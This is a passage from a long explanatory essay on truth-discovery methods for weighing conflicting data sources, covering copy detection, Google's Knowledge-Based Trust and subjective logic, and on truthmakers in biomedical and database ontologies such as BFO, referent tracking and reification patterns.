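confidence in a claim = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the reliabilities of the *k* sources that make the claim. The claim is false only if all of them are wrong, and the chance of that is the product of their separate chances of error if their errors are independent. A source's new reliability is the average confidence in its claims, and the calculation then repeats.

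Suppose an airport's website gives a flight's departure time as 10:15, and two travel websites give 10:40. The airport website's reliability is 0.9, and each travel website's is 0.6. A third travel website, also with a reliability of 0.6, then copies its time from one of the other two travel websites.

| Claim | Sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | The airport | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 10:40 | Two travel websites | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 |
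| 10:40 | Two travel websites and the copier | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936 |

The copier provides no new evidence about the flight, but it makes 10:40 win.

The formula has another fault, which is that it ignores the evidence against each claim. The first two confidences add up to 1.74, although the flight can't have left at both times. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used a Bayesian model that compares the rival claims directly. In its simplest form, a source that makes a mistake is equally likely to give any of *n* wrong answers. If the two times were equally likely to begin with, then without the copier:

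- the chance of seeing these claims if 10:15 is right is 0.9 × (0.4/*n*)²;
- the chance of seeing them if 10:40 is right is (0.1/*n*) × 0.6²;
- the odds in favour of 10:15 are therefore 4/*n* to 1.

If there is only one possible wrong answer, the airport's time is four times as likely to be right as the travel websites' time. If there are ten, the websites' time is two and a half times as likely to be right as the airport's. Two sources that get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong answer, but two that independently get a departure time wrong will rarely give the same wrong time. So whether one source with an accuracy of 0.9 should outweigh two with an accuracy of 0.6 depends on how many wrong answers are possible.

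### Copied errors

The same reasoning makes it possible to detect copying. Independent sources may agree on an answer because it is true, but they seldom agree on a false one. Suppose that two websites are each wrong 40% of the time and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to 1.6% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they will share a wrong answer on about 32%. Copying therefore makes a shared error about 20 times as likely but a shared true answer only about 1.5 times as likely, so in this example one shared error is about as strong evidence of copying as seven shared true answers.

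Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which five sources list where five computer scientists work. The first source is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, with some mistakes, so a majority vote gets three employers wrong. If the copiers are ignored, voting gets four right. The first source then looks more accurate than the second and third, so its answer is used for the fifth scientist.

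However, recognising a shared error requires knowing which answers are wrong. Someone who starts by accepting the majority's answers would see that the first two sources share two answers that look like errors, and might suspect them of copying. The method alternates between estimating the copying and estimating the truth, but it can still go wrong if its starting guess is bad enough. Copiers may check some of what they copy, so the method reduces their votes instead of ignoring them. If a website copies 80% of its answers from one source, its agreement with that source counts as a fifth of a vote.

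Copying between websites can make the most common value less reliable. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) used data collected from 55 stock websites in July 2011 and 38 flight websites that December. Sources disagreed on 70% of the items. For flights, the most common value was right 86.4% of the time, and removing known copiers raised this to 92.7%. One group of four flight websites gave identical data that was right only 53% of the time. For stocks, the improvement was smaller, from 90.8% to 92.3%, because the largest group of copiers copied from an accurate source.

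An answer counts as "right" here if it matches the reference answer. The reference answers came from three airlines' websites for flights and from a vote among five popular financial websites for stocks. Li, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to create reference answers without observing the real world in person. An airline is probably a good authority on when its planes left, but these percentages still compare records with other records.

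### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried truth discovery on a much larger scale. Search engines had judged websites by signals such as links, which mostly reflect popularity. The researchers proposed judging them by how many of their claims were correct. From 2.8 billion claims in the form of triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), they estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

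Programs had extracted these triples from web pages and often misread them. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the eight pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Counting each reading as a separate source would produce a tie. The researchers' model estimated the accuracy of the pages separately from that of the programs, so that a good page didn't lose trust because a bad program had misread it. This is an improvement, since a page can't be true or false about something it doesn't mention.

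The reference answers came mostly from Freebase, a large database that Google then owned. The researchers labelled a triple true if it was in Freebase. They labelled it false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and property, and left it out if Freebase had none. This applies the closed-world assumption to one property at a time. They also labelled some triples false because they broke simple rules, such as a triple that gave an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds. If Freebase had the wrong birthplace for someone, a page with the right one would have counted as mistaken.

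The model could start by assuming that every website was equally reliable, or by using Freebase to estimate the reliability of each. Using Freebase roughly halved the error, from 0.105 to 0.054 on a measure where 0 is perfect. But that measure also depended on Freebase, so some of the improvement may have been closer agreement with Freebase rather than with the world.

The researchers also checked ten triples by hand from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of the websites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their triples were trivial, off-topic or badly extracted, not because too many were false. Only 20 of the 85 did well on PageRank, Google's link-based measure. By contrast, 14 of 15 popular gossip websites were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. This is good evidence that a high trust score indicated trustworthiness.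 Since the sample included only high scorers, it doesn't show how many accurate websites received low scores.

The system didn't look for copying, because nobody knew how to do so for billions of sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes existing techniques as comparing every pair of sources in every round. A million websites would make about 500 billion pairs.

### Questions with several true answers

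Knowledge-Based Trust assumed that each question has one true answer. This holds for a date of birth but not for a person's children. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues knew this but kept the assumption for simplicity, since earlier work had found that it worked well in practice even for questions with several true answers.

The assumption can still cause serious mistakes. If Tom has three children, Anna, Tim and Lucas, a single-truth method that treats each name as a rival answer has to divide a total probability of 1 among them, so three equally well-supported names can get at most a third each. Some methods treat the whole list as one answer, but then "Anna and Tim" counts as wrong, although it only omits a name. Fang and colleagues recommend scoring each name separately. "Anna and Tim" then has perfect precision, because both names are right, and a recall of two thirds, because one is missing.

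Later methods dropped the assumption that each question has only one true answer. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) distinguished sources that include false answers from sources that leave out true ones. For example, a bookshop that lists only the first author of each book makes few false claims but omits many true ones. A single reliability score can't distinguish these two kinds of error. If a shop that usually lists every author leaves out Carla, this is evidence that she isn't an author of the book. This inference is a weaker and more reasonable version of the closed-world assumption, because it depends on how complete the shop's lists have been. *Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* (2017) allowed several true answers but still treated conflicts between answers as evidence against some of them, on the grounds that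 most questions have only a few true answers.

*Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on questions with one true answer and questions with several, including who wrote books listed by 894 sources. It uses voting and the 2012 method as baselines. It also points out that a single source can be much more reliable on some subjects than on others.

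Allowing several answers doesn't help if the question is ambiguous. Li, Dong and colleagues examined a sample of conflicts by hand and found that ambiguity caused 33% of those about flights. Some websites gave the time the plane took off, while most gave the time it left the gate. If a plane left the gate at 10:15 and took off at 10:40, both times are true answers to different questions, but a truth discovery method would reject one and trust its source less. Splitting "departure time" into two columns before running any algorithm would solve this. The financial website Bloomberg had a similar problem. It scored only 83%, possibly because it defined some statistics differently from the reference websites.

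Some questions have no true answer. If supervaluationists are right about Plot 17, "forest" and "not forest" are both untrue of it, but a method that has to choose will pick one and raise the trust scores of the sources that gave it. The number of true answers depends on the question and the world, so the designer has to decide for each column whether there can be one, several or none. South Africa's population register, for example, contains thousands of customary marriages in which one person has two spouses. A program that allowed only one spouse per person would have to reject a true record in each case.

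### Can a method have every good property?

Most researchers test these methods on datasets. Singleton and Booth (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Truth Discovery*, asked instead which general principles a method should satisfy. (They use "fact" for any claim a source makes, including false ones. "Answer" is clearer here.) Their principles include:

- Coherence: sources with more believable answers rank higher, and so do answers with more trustworthy sources.
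- Symmetry: only the pattern of claims matters, not the names of the sources or answers.
- Monotonicity: an extra supporter always improves an answer's position.
- Independence: the ranking of answers to one question depends only on claims about that question.

Each sounds reasonable, but no method can satisfy them all. The photographs show why:

1. By independence, only the claims about the first photograph matter to it. "Wolf" and "dog" have one supporter each, so by symmetry they tie.
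2. "Cat" has more supporters than "lynx", so by independence, symmetry and monotonicity it ranks higher.
3. Ben's answers are therefore as good as Ana's for the first photograph and better for the second. By coherence, Ben ranks above Ana.
4. By coherence again, "dog" ranks above "wolf", because its supporter is more trustworthy. This contradicts step 1.

(The 2020 paper splits coherence into two axioms, so it counts five that conflict.) Singleton and Booth conclude that independence should go. This is clearly right, since the purpose of truth discovery is to learn about a source from its answers to other questions. They replace it with a weaker rule that the ranking of answers must not depend on claims unconnected to those answers by any chain of sources, answers and questions. The version of Sums in the table above satisfies this rule as well as coherence and symmetry. They conjectured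 that it also satisfies monotonicity, but hadn't proved it as of 2022. The standard version of Sums, which rescales the scores after each round, fails both monotonicity and the weaker rule.

Monotonicity is less attractive when sources copy each other, because a copier shouldn't improve an answer's position. Singleton and Booth explicitly assume that sources don't copy or collude. Their principles also don't require answers to match the world, so a method could satisfy every principle they recommend and still be wrong about most questions if most of the sources were wrong.

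### Eight confirmations

A single score also hides how much evidence lies behind it. If nobody has ever checked a source, its reliability might be set at 0.5, and so might that of a source that was right 100 times and wrong 100 times. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which he published in 2001, keeps these cases apart. It represents an opinion about a claim or a source by three numbers that sum to 1:

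belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

To get a single probability from an opinion, one shares out the uncertainty using a base rate, the probability one would assign without any specific evidence:

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

In the usual version, a source with *r* confirmed claims and *s* failed ones gets a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), a disbelief of *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With a base rate of 0.5, some examples are:

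| Confirmed | Failed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 89 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

After eight confirmations and no failures, the expected probability that the source's next claim is true is 0.9. It is less than 1 because eight successes don't rule out an occasional error. The last source has the same expected probability but much less uncertainty, so one more failure would hardly change it. A failure would reduce the third source's expected probability to about 0.82. The base rate matters when evidence is scarce. If only a tenth of claims from similar sources were true, the eight confirmations would give 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82.

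Subjective logic also handles second-hand claims sensibly. Suppose Ben's opinion of Ana is the one in the third row, and she tells him she is certain that a flight left on time. Under Jøsang's standard rule, Ben ends up with a belief of 0.8 that it did, an uncertainty of 0.2 and no disbelief, because doubts about Ana don't give him a reason to think the flight was late.

But the formulas don't define what counts as a confirmation. If seven of the eight confirmations were copies of the first, the source has had only one, and the expected probability should be 0.67. If "confirmed" means that another website agreed, 0.9 is the expected probability of agreement with that website. It is the expected probability of truth only if someone or something checked the claims against what happened.

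### Agreement and independent observation

All these methods aim at correspondence. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues explicitly define a website's accuracy as the probability that its values are consistent with the real world. What the methods measure, though, is agreement, and they treat it as evidence of truth. Singleton (2020), in *Truth Discovery*, warns that a group of sources that consistently agree can come out as highly trustworthy whether or not they are right. (On coherence theories of truth, a suitable kind of agreement would be what truth is.)

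The survey by Li, Gao and colleagues contains an example that shows this limitation, although they use it to show how well truth discovery works. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
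| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time. According to the survey, truth discovery can detect this and choose Hawaii, although two of the three sources give Kenya. But the table doesn't contain enough information for that. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once. Swapping Source 2 with Source 3 and Washington with Obama leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. So a method that starts with equal weights and uses only this pattern must treat Hawaii just as it treats Maryland. If it chooses Virginia for Washington, it must choose Kenya for Obama. This resembles Putnam's shuffle, in which swapping the people left the truth of every sentence unchanged.

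One check from outside the table would break the symmetry. If hospital records confirm that Obama was born in Hawaii, Source 3 has made a mistake that Source 2 has not, which is a reason to prefer Source 2's birthplace for Gandhi, Porbandar, to Source 3's, Mumbai. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) formalises this reasoning and illustrates it with a hospital example. Two sources disagree about whether a patient has a condition. A fully reliable source then shows that one of them was wrong about the same condition in another patient. If we assume that at least one of the two is an expert, we should believe the other source about the first patient.

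The hospital's record of a birth is also a record, but it is better evidence than a fourth website because someone who was present recorded where the birth took place without relying on the other sources. A digital signature doesn't add this kind of independent observation, since it can show who made a claim but not whether the claim is true.

Agreement can be excellent evidence when sources are independent. If 101 sources each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Singleton describes formal work on "truth-tracking" with similar results, in which a method finds the truth with near certainty as the number of sources grows. These results depend on assumptions about the sources' reliability and independence,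 and the claims alone can't fully establish either.

Recent systems differ in how much they rely on agreement. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a store shared by AI agents that must accept or reject each entry immediately, whereas truth discovery recalculates everything at once. The system counts only evidence that its own software has verified, ignores the agents' reported confidence, and keeps a separate trust score for each subject. It can also withhold a decision. This improves on counting votes if the verification relies on something other than another agent's claim.

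*ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how language models handle conflicting documents, treats all documents equally. When its developers had a model assess the documents' trustworthiness before answering, the model's score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two tests. One measures whether a model changes its estimate more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and the other measures whether it changes its estimate more when a claim brings it closer to the truth. A model that always followed the more reliable source would do well on the first test but could do badly on the second when that source was wrong.

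Testing how well such a method works requires some answers from outside it. Fang and colleagues report that the reference answers for common datasets usually cover less than 10% of the questions. In their experiments with artificial data, they couldn't rank twelve methods correctly until the answers covered 60%. They propose ranking methods without reference answers, by how probable each method's results make the observed claims. This ranking also uses only the claims, so it would favour a method that explained a widely copied error well.

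A few checks are still useful, because estimating how often one method is right is much easier than ranking twelve similar methods. If an airport chose 100 flights at random and had someone at the gate record when each one left, a method that gets 93% of departure times right would probably score within about five percentage points of 93% on those flights.

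## Truthmakers in computer ontologies, 2004 to 2026

Before a program can combine records from two hospitals, somebody has to decide what kinds of things the records are about. An ontology helps by listing these kinds, such as diseases and organs, and the relations between them. Ontology builders have long disagreed about whether such a list describes reality or only our concepts of it.

Most builders of computer ontologies took them to describe concepts, accepting some version of Tom Gruber's definition of an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization". In *Beyond Concepts*, Barry Smith (2004) argued that this view replaces claims about reality with claims about concepts. Biologists' ontologies contain lines such as "lytic vacuole is_a vacuole", which places one kind of cell compartment under a more general kind. A biologist who writes this line is making a claim about cells, but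 on the concept view it means only that "lytic vacuole" has a narrower meaning than "vacuole". Smith also thought that the concept view makes it hard to tell a good ontology from a bad one. An ontology could carefully specify the concepts used by believers in alien implants and still be useless to a surgeon.

One argument for the concept view is that we can know things only as our minds take them in, so we really know only our own concepts. Smith replied, borrowing from the philosopher David Stove, that we can eat oysters only as our bodies take them in, but we still eat oysters. Another argument starts from scientific error. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, which doesn't exist, so it seems the word "phlogiston" must refer to a concept. Smith answered that the word referred to nothing, and that ontologists should correct such errors as they find them. This seems right, since giving every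 word a concept to refer to would hide the difference between "phlogiston" and "oxygen".

Smith, writing about natural science, suggested that the concept view had spread partly because many ontologies covered commerce, law and public administration, whose subject matter is "in some sense merely 'conceptual'". He conceded more than he needed to, because Ana's marriage depends on what people accept but isn't a concept, and an official can be wrong about it.

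### Realism as a set of rules

Smith and Werner Ceusters, a specialist in medical informatics, turned this view into a method for building ontologies. Their 2010 paper *Ontological realism* describes it as a methodology rather than a philosophical doctrine. Ontology builders who follow it assume that each general term in a scientific ontology refers to a type, or "universal", which many particular things can share. For example, "AIDS is spreading very rapidly through Asia" is about a collection of particular cases, while "AIDS is caused by the HIV virus" is about a type of disease.

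Several practical rules go with this assumption:

- Include a term only if there is experimental evidence that it has instances. The Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists use to describe what the products of genes do, added "retinol dehydrogenase activity" only after experiments had found molecules with that function.
- Leave out terms that describe the state of our knowledge, such as "known allergy". An allergy doesn't become a different kind of condition when a doctor discovers it.
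- Withdraw a term as soon as it turns out to refer to nothing.

Smith and his colleagues also created Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a short list of very general categories for other ontologies to build on. Independent continuants, such as patients and organs, persist through time and don't need a bearer. Dependent continuants, such as headaches, also persist but can't exist without a bearer, such as a patient. Occurrents, such as operations, unfold over time. Mulligan and colleagues had proposed headaches and collisions as truthmakers in 1984, and BFO has categories for both. By 2010 some 75 projects in the life sciences were using BFO.

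The categories affect what a database can express. Logicians usually write "Werner has a headache" as HasHeadache(Werner), in which no symbol refers to the headache. Smith and Ceusters would write it as "there is an *x* such that *x* is a headache and Werner has *x*". A doctor can then add that *x* has lasted two hours or that Werner is taking aspirin for it.

They also used the method to find mistakes in existing vocabularies. The US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus listed "France" and "door" as geographic areas and treated both as conceptual entities. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, had defined a concept as a "unit of thought" and a disorder as a concept containing a pathological process, which implied that some units of thought contain pathological processes.

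### Do the benefits depend on universals?

Gary Merrill, a philosopher who had worked on drug-safety software, accepted many of these criticisms of older vocabularies. But he argued that neither the criticisms nor the sound parts of the method required belief in universals. Scientists have to decide whether to use a predicate such as "has the flu" and then test which people it applies to. He saw no role for a flu universal in either step.

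Smith and Ceusters replied that Merrill's account of testing is circular. They argued that anyone who asks whether "has the flu" applies to Jim has to find out whether Jim has the flu, and that there must be something repeatable to look for in him and in other patients. This reply is unconvincing, because a laboratory can find influenza virus in Jim's swab and in Ana's without deciding whether the two infections also share a universal. Jim's infection is a sufficient truthmaker for "Jim has the flu", just as either of Cyril's infections was for "Cyril has viral hepatitis".

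Smith and Ceusters also made two concessions that support Merrill's main point. They said that someone who rejects universals can treat talk of them as a manner of speaking and still get the method's full practical benefit. They compared shared standards to a rule about which side of the road to drive on, where the rule helps even if the choice of side was arbitrary. So the number of projects using BFO is evidence that researchers wanted a common standard, not that its categories match reality. Requiring evidence that instances exist probably does more to connect an ontology with the world, and people who doubt universals can adopt that requirement too. In a reply published the same year, Merrill alleged that Smith and Ceusters's position was incoherent and proposed an alternative.

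Merrill's best-known example was "Non-smokers are less susceptible to cardio-pulmonary diseases than are smokers". There could be good evidence for this, but Smith and Ceusters deny that adding "non" to the name of a universal gives the name of another universal. Merrill inferred that they might have to reject the evidence. They replied that "non-smoker" can mean either anything that doesn't smoke, including a glass of water and the number seven, or a human being who takes part in no acts of smoking. Medical researchers use the narrower meaning, and an ontology can define it from the types *human being* and *act of smoking*. This answers Merrill, but it doesn't supply a truthmaker for "Carla is a non-smoker", which is still partly a claim about what she doesn't do.

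In *Realism for scientific ontologies*, also published in 2010, Dumontier and Hoehndorf objected to the rule that every term must have instances. It is hard to show whether some things exist, particularly unobservable ones such as elementary particles, and scientists need to discuss theories before anyone knows whether the things they describe exist. For example, physicists had not yet found the Higgs boson at the time, but they could hardly design experiments to look for it without a word for it.

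Smith and Ceusters answered that the rule applies only to reference ontologies, which cover settled science. Researchers can put "Higgs boson" in a separate ontology built for a particular purpose and give it a provisional identifier. Chemists do something similar. Their international union, IUPAC, gives a predicted element a provisional name and replaces it with a formal one only after verifying that somebody has made the element. (Smith and Ceusters's own illustration wrongly lists the graviton among the particles that the Standard Model of physics predicts, so provisional identifiers would be useful to ontologists as well.)

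The proposal solves the practical problem. It is also a partial concession to the concept view, because before the discovery physicists could share only a description of what the particle would be like, which is roughly what many people mean by a concept.

### Giving each condition its own identifier

In *Tracking referents in electronic health records*, Ceusters and Smith (2005) applied the same ideas to individual patients. They complained that health records contain what people say about a patient's condition but have no direct way to refer to the condition itself. Patients usually have their own identifiers, and Ceusters and Smith proposed giving one to every clinically important particular, including each disorder, affected body part and treatment. They called this referent tracking.

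Ceusters and Smith explain in *Referent Tracking and its Applications* that the purpose of referent tracking is to avoid ambiguous descriptions such as "pimple on nose". Suppose entries in Ana's record from March and June each mention a fracture of the left wrist. A reader can't tell whether she broke her wrist twice or went back about the same injury. If the March fracture is number 103, a June entry about 103 concerns the same injury, while an entry about 104 concerns a new one.

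A referent-tracking statement also includes who made it and when. A typical one might be "On 3 March Dr Evans stated that 103 has been an instance of *fracture*, as a named ontology uses that term, since 2 March." According to Smith and Ceusters, making this statement commits Dr Evans to believing that 103 is a particular thing, that the named source is an ontology, that "fracture" refers to a type, and that 103 has belonged to that type since 2 March. If any of these beliefs is wrong, the statement is false.

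This takes work because ordinary records leave a lot implicit. A code for a fractured right arm, for example, implies that there is an arm. *What Particulars are Referred to in EHR Data* (2007) illustrates how to break down one health-record application's data to fit the method. *Strategies for referent tracking in electronic health records* (2006) argues that hospitals would need only minor technical changes but that the people who code records would need "a radically different mindset". According to *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions* (2020), researchers have since tried the method for purposes as varied as diagnosing schizophrenia, monitoring patient safety and managing digital rights. These projects show that the method is flexible, but not that hospitals make fewer mistakes when they use it.

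### What was a wrong diagnosis about?

A mistaken diagnosis is a good test of referent tracking, because the record may contain an identifier for something that never existed. Suppose Dev goes to his doctor feeling tired and thirsty. She gives his illness the number 207 and records that 207 is an instance of type 1 diabetes. She may have been wrong in different ways, or right by accident:

| What was really the case | What 207 refers to | What to correct |
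|---|---|---|
| Dev has type 2 diabetes | His diabetes | The type |
| Dev is healthy, and the laboratory mixed up two samples | Nothing | The identifier, which is obsolete |
| Dev has type 1 diabetes, but the doctor read another patient's results | His diabetes | The evidence cited for the diagnosis |

The entry in the top row of the table depends on how 207 got its reference. If the number stands for whatever illness was causing Dev's symptoms, it refers to his type 2 diabetes, and the doctor has merely misclassified it. If it stands for "the type 1 diabetes that Dev has", it refers to nothing. The causal reading is more useful because Dev's earlier test results and treatments stay attached to the right illness after somebody corrects the type. A hospital can make this reading its rule by numbering the problem under investigation before anyone diagnoses it.

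Hogan and Ceusters (2016), in *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, point out that current record systems make it difficult to tell these cases apart. In their analysis, a misdiagnosis can refer to individual things and to types even though no arrangement of things in the world corresponds to the whole statement. Russell treated Othello's false belief in much the same way. The mixed-up samples are a harder case because one of the things the statement is supposed to refer to, illness 207, doesn't exist, though the diagnosis is still about Dev and type 1 diabetes.

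In the bottom row of the table, the doctor's statement is true by luck. Nothing in its content distinguishes it from a sound diagnosis, so Hogan and Ceusters argue that a system also has to record where a diagnosis came from.

*Ontological interpretation of biomedical database content* (2017) criticises referent tracking on the grounds that false diagnoses and abandoned care plans leave it with identifiers that refer to nothing. Smith and Ceusters had an answer for some such cases, which was to let a hospital reserve an identifier for something that may never exist, such as an X-ray image that has been ordered but not yet taken, or "Murther", a psychiatric patient's name for something that may not be real. The identifier becomes permanent if the thing turns out to exist, and obsolete if it doesn't. But Dev's doctor had no doubts and so no reason to reserve an identifier. The one she assigned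 would have looked like all the others until somebody repeated the test.

Dev may have taken insulin for weeks because of the diagnosis, so marking 207 as obsolete is better than deleting it. Smith and Ceusters allow ontologies to represent beliefs as well as what those beliefs are about, so the hospital can also give the diagnosis itself an identifier. "The doctor diagnosed Dev with type 1 diabetes" remains true, and its truthmaker is what she did that day.

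### Strong and weak truthmakers

Referent tracking requires designers to identify many things. The computer scientists Nicola Guarino and Giancarlo Guizzardi offer a more selective rule. In Guarino's version, given in an abstract in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2026 Foundations and Tools* (2026), the domain should include the truthmakers of the propositions a designer wants to represent. The domain here is the set of things a schema can refer to. The row Married(Ana, Ben) refers only to two people, not to their wedding or their marriage. Giving the marriage its own identifier and columns is an example of reification.

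To apply the rule, a designer needs to know what counts as a truthmaker. Guarino, Sales and Guizzardi, in *Reification and Truthmaking Patterns* (2018), use two definitions:

- A strong truthmaker makes a proposition true just by existing. This is the necessitation condition.
- A weak truthmaker makes a proposition true by being the way it is. The philosopher Josh Parsons, who proposed this idea in 1999, held that the proposition can't become false without an intrinsic change in its weak truthmaker.

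An intrinsic change is a change in the thing itself. A mother doesn't change intrinsically when her son grows taller than her, because only his height has changed.

Guarino and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a rose that is red at first and later turns brown. The rose exists in both periods, so its existence alone can't make "this rose is red" true. The strong truthmaker is a state, the rose's being red, which ends when the colour changes. The rose itself is a weak truthmaker in both periods, first for the claim that it is red and then for the claim that it is brown, because how the rose is at the time makes each claim true.

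| | "This rose is red", before the change | "This rose is brown", after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong truthmaker | The state of being red | The state of being brown |
| Weak truthmaker | The rose | The same rose |
| Minimal weak truthmaker | The rose's colour | The same colour, with a different value |

A weak truthmaker is minimal if none of its parts or qualities is also a truthmaker for the same proposition. A whole rose isn't a minimal truthmaker for the proposition that the rose is red, because its petals are also a truthmaker for it. The petals aren't minimal either, because their colour is also a truthmaker.

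The colour here is an individual quality. It belongs to this rose alone, even if another rose has exactly the same shade, and it lasts while its value changes from red to brown, just as a person's weight lasts while its value goes up and down. Philosophers more often propose the rose's particular redness as the truthmaker, but that redness disappears when the rose turns brown. In *Ontological Analysis as a Search for Truthmakers*, the slides for his 2026 talk, Guarino argues that colour also explains more. "The rose is red because of its redness" hardly explains anything, while "because of its colour" at least identifies the relevant aspect of the rose.

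Some propositions need no extra item in the schema. "This is a rose" is true because of what the thing is, so the rose itself is a strong truthmaker and is already in the domain. Guarino also holds that necessary truths need no truthmakers. Excluding them makes sense, because anything, including Restall's ice floe, would pass Parsons's test as the truthmaker for a truth that can't become false.

### "The rose is not red"

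Weak truthmaking works well for some negative truths. A strong truthmaker for "this rose is not red" must be something whose existence rules out the rose's being red, and the problem of finding one led Russell to negative facts. The minimal weak truthmaker is easy to find. It is the rose's colour, because the sentence can't become false unless that colour changes, whereas the rose's weight could change without affecting whether the sentence is true. A database needs only one entry for the colour. If its value is brown, "the rose is brown" and "the rose is not red" are both true.

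The method works here because every rose has some colour. It is less clear how to treat an odourless liquid. A designer could give each liquid a smell whose value may be "none", but that value seems to be just the absence of a smell. "There is no rose in this vase" is harder still. Adding a rose wouldn't change the vase intrinsically, so the weak truthmaker has to be something larger, such as the room with everything in it. For "no unicorn exists", it would presumably have to be the whole universe, which doesn't help a designer decide which tables to create.

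Guarino doesn't claim that every truth has a truthmaker, a view called maximalism, and a designer has little reason to want that view. He quotes Parsons's modest position that only simple contingent truths need truthmakers and that more complicated truths depend on the simple ones, much as in logical atomism.

### From attributes to qualities

A florist's database might start with a single table, Rose(number, colour). Guarino and colleagues describe three ways to expand it, which they call truthmaking patterns:

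| Pattern | What the designer adds | What the database can then express |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | An item for each rose's colour | Ana likes this rose's colour |
| Strong | An item for each period of being one colour | This rose was red for nine days |
| Full | Both, with a link between them | Ana likes the colour, which was red for nine days |

In *Relationships and Events* (2016), Guarino and Guizzardi compare two ways to represent an employee's mood in a database. A table of employees with a "mood" column containing "happy" or "sad" can represent that Mary is sad. If her mood is a separate item, the database can also represent that the mood got much worse last week and was the reason she did little work.

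Tables with a start date and an end date for each value are common in databases, and designers didn't need the theory of truthmakers to invent this strong pattern. The theory gives them a reason to choose between the patterns. A florist who cares how long roses stay red needs to store states, while one who wants to record what customers think of a colour needs an item for the colour.

### "Taller than"

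A school might record in 2020 that Ana is taller than her son Tom by entering the row Taller(Ana, Tom). By 2026 Tom has grown and the row is false, although nobody has touched it. The minimal weak truthmaker for the row was the combination of Ana's height and Tom's height, so the rule tells the designer to store those instead:

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's height | 168 cm | 168 cm |
| Tom's height | 150 cm | 176 cm |
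| What a program can work out | Ana is taller by 18 cm | Tom is taller by 8 cm |

The same two heights can make it true at different times that Ana is taller, that Tom is taller or that they are equally tall, so the school needs only one new measurement when Tom grows. Because heights lie on a single scale, if Ana is taller than Tom and Tom is taller than Carla, Ana must be taller than Carla. In a table of Taller rows, somebody would have to add this as a rule. A designer who wanted to know how long Ana had been taller than Tom could add a strong truthmaker, the state of her being taller, which ended when Tom caught up.

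Guizzardi had earlier thought that comparisons like this shouldn't have items of their own, because they follow from the properties of the things compared. He and Guarino changed their view in 2016, partly because people want to keep track of differences in height or temperature. They now recommend reifying a relation, or giving it its own item, if it holds because of qualities of the things it relates. Under this rule, a designer wouldn't reify the comparison between two heights, since one exceeds the other because of the heights themselves. Reifying that comparison too would start an infinite regress.

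The method works well for comparing heights, but storing measurements instead of comparisons is also ordinary good practice. Sexton and colleagues recommended the same for forests when they proposed recording tree cover.

### "Married to"

Measuring Ana and Ben separately won't show whether they are married to each other. Guarino and Guizzardi explain the marriage by the commitments and obligations that Ana has towards Ben and the matching ones he has towards her. Each is a relational quality, which belongs to one person but couldn't exist without the other. A marriage involves many of these qualities, such as duties to live together and help each other, and none alone is enough to make the couple married. The weak truthmaker is the sum of them all, which Guizzardi calls a relator and which is founded on the wedding.

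Suppose, as before, that Ana and Ben married in 2015 and divorced in 2022. The schema might change as follows:

| | Table | Example row |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Married(spouse, spouse) | Ana, Ben |
| After | Wedding(number, date, officer) | W1, 6 June 2015, Naidoo |
| After | Marriage(number, wedding, end date) | M1, W1, 3 May 2022 |
| After | Commitment(marriage, who owes it, to whom, what) | M1, Ana, Ben, support |
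| After | Commitment(marriage, who owes it, to whom, what) | M1, Ben, Ana, support |

A program no longer needs a row recording that they are married. To find out whether they were married on a given day, it checks whether a marriage between them had begun by then and hadn't ended, which gives "yes" for a day in 2018 and "no" for today. If they marry each other again, the database records a second wedding and a second marriage. The old table couldn't record both marriages, because a relation in Codd's sense is a set and can't contain the same pair twice.

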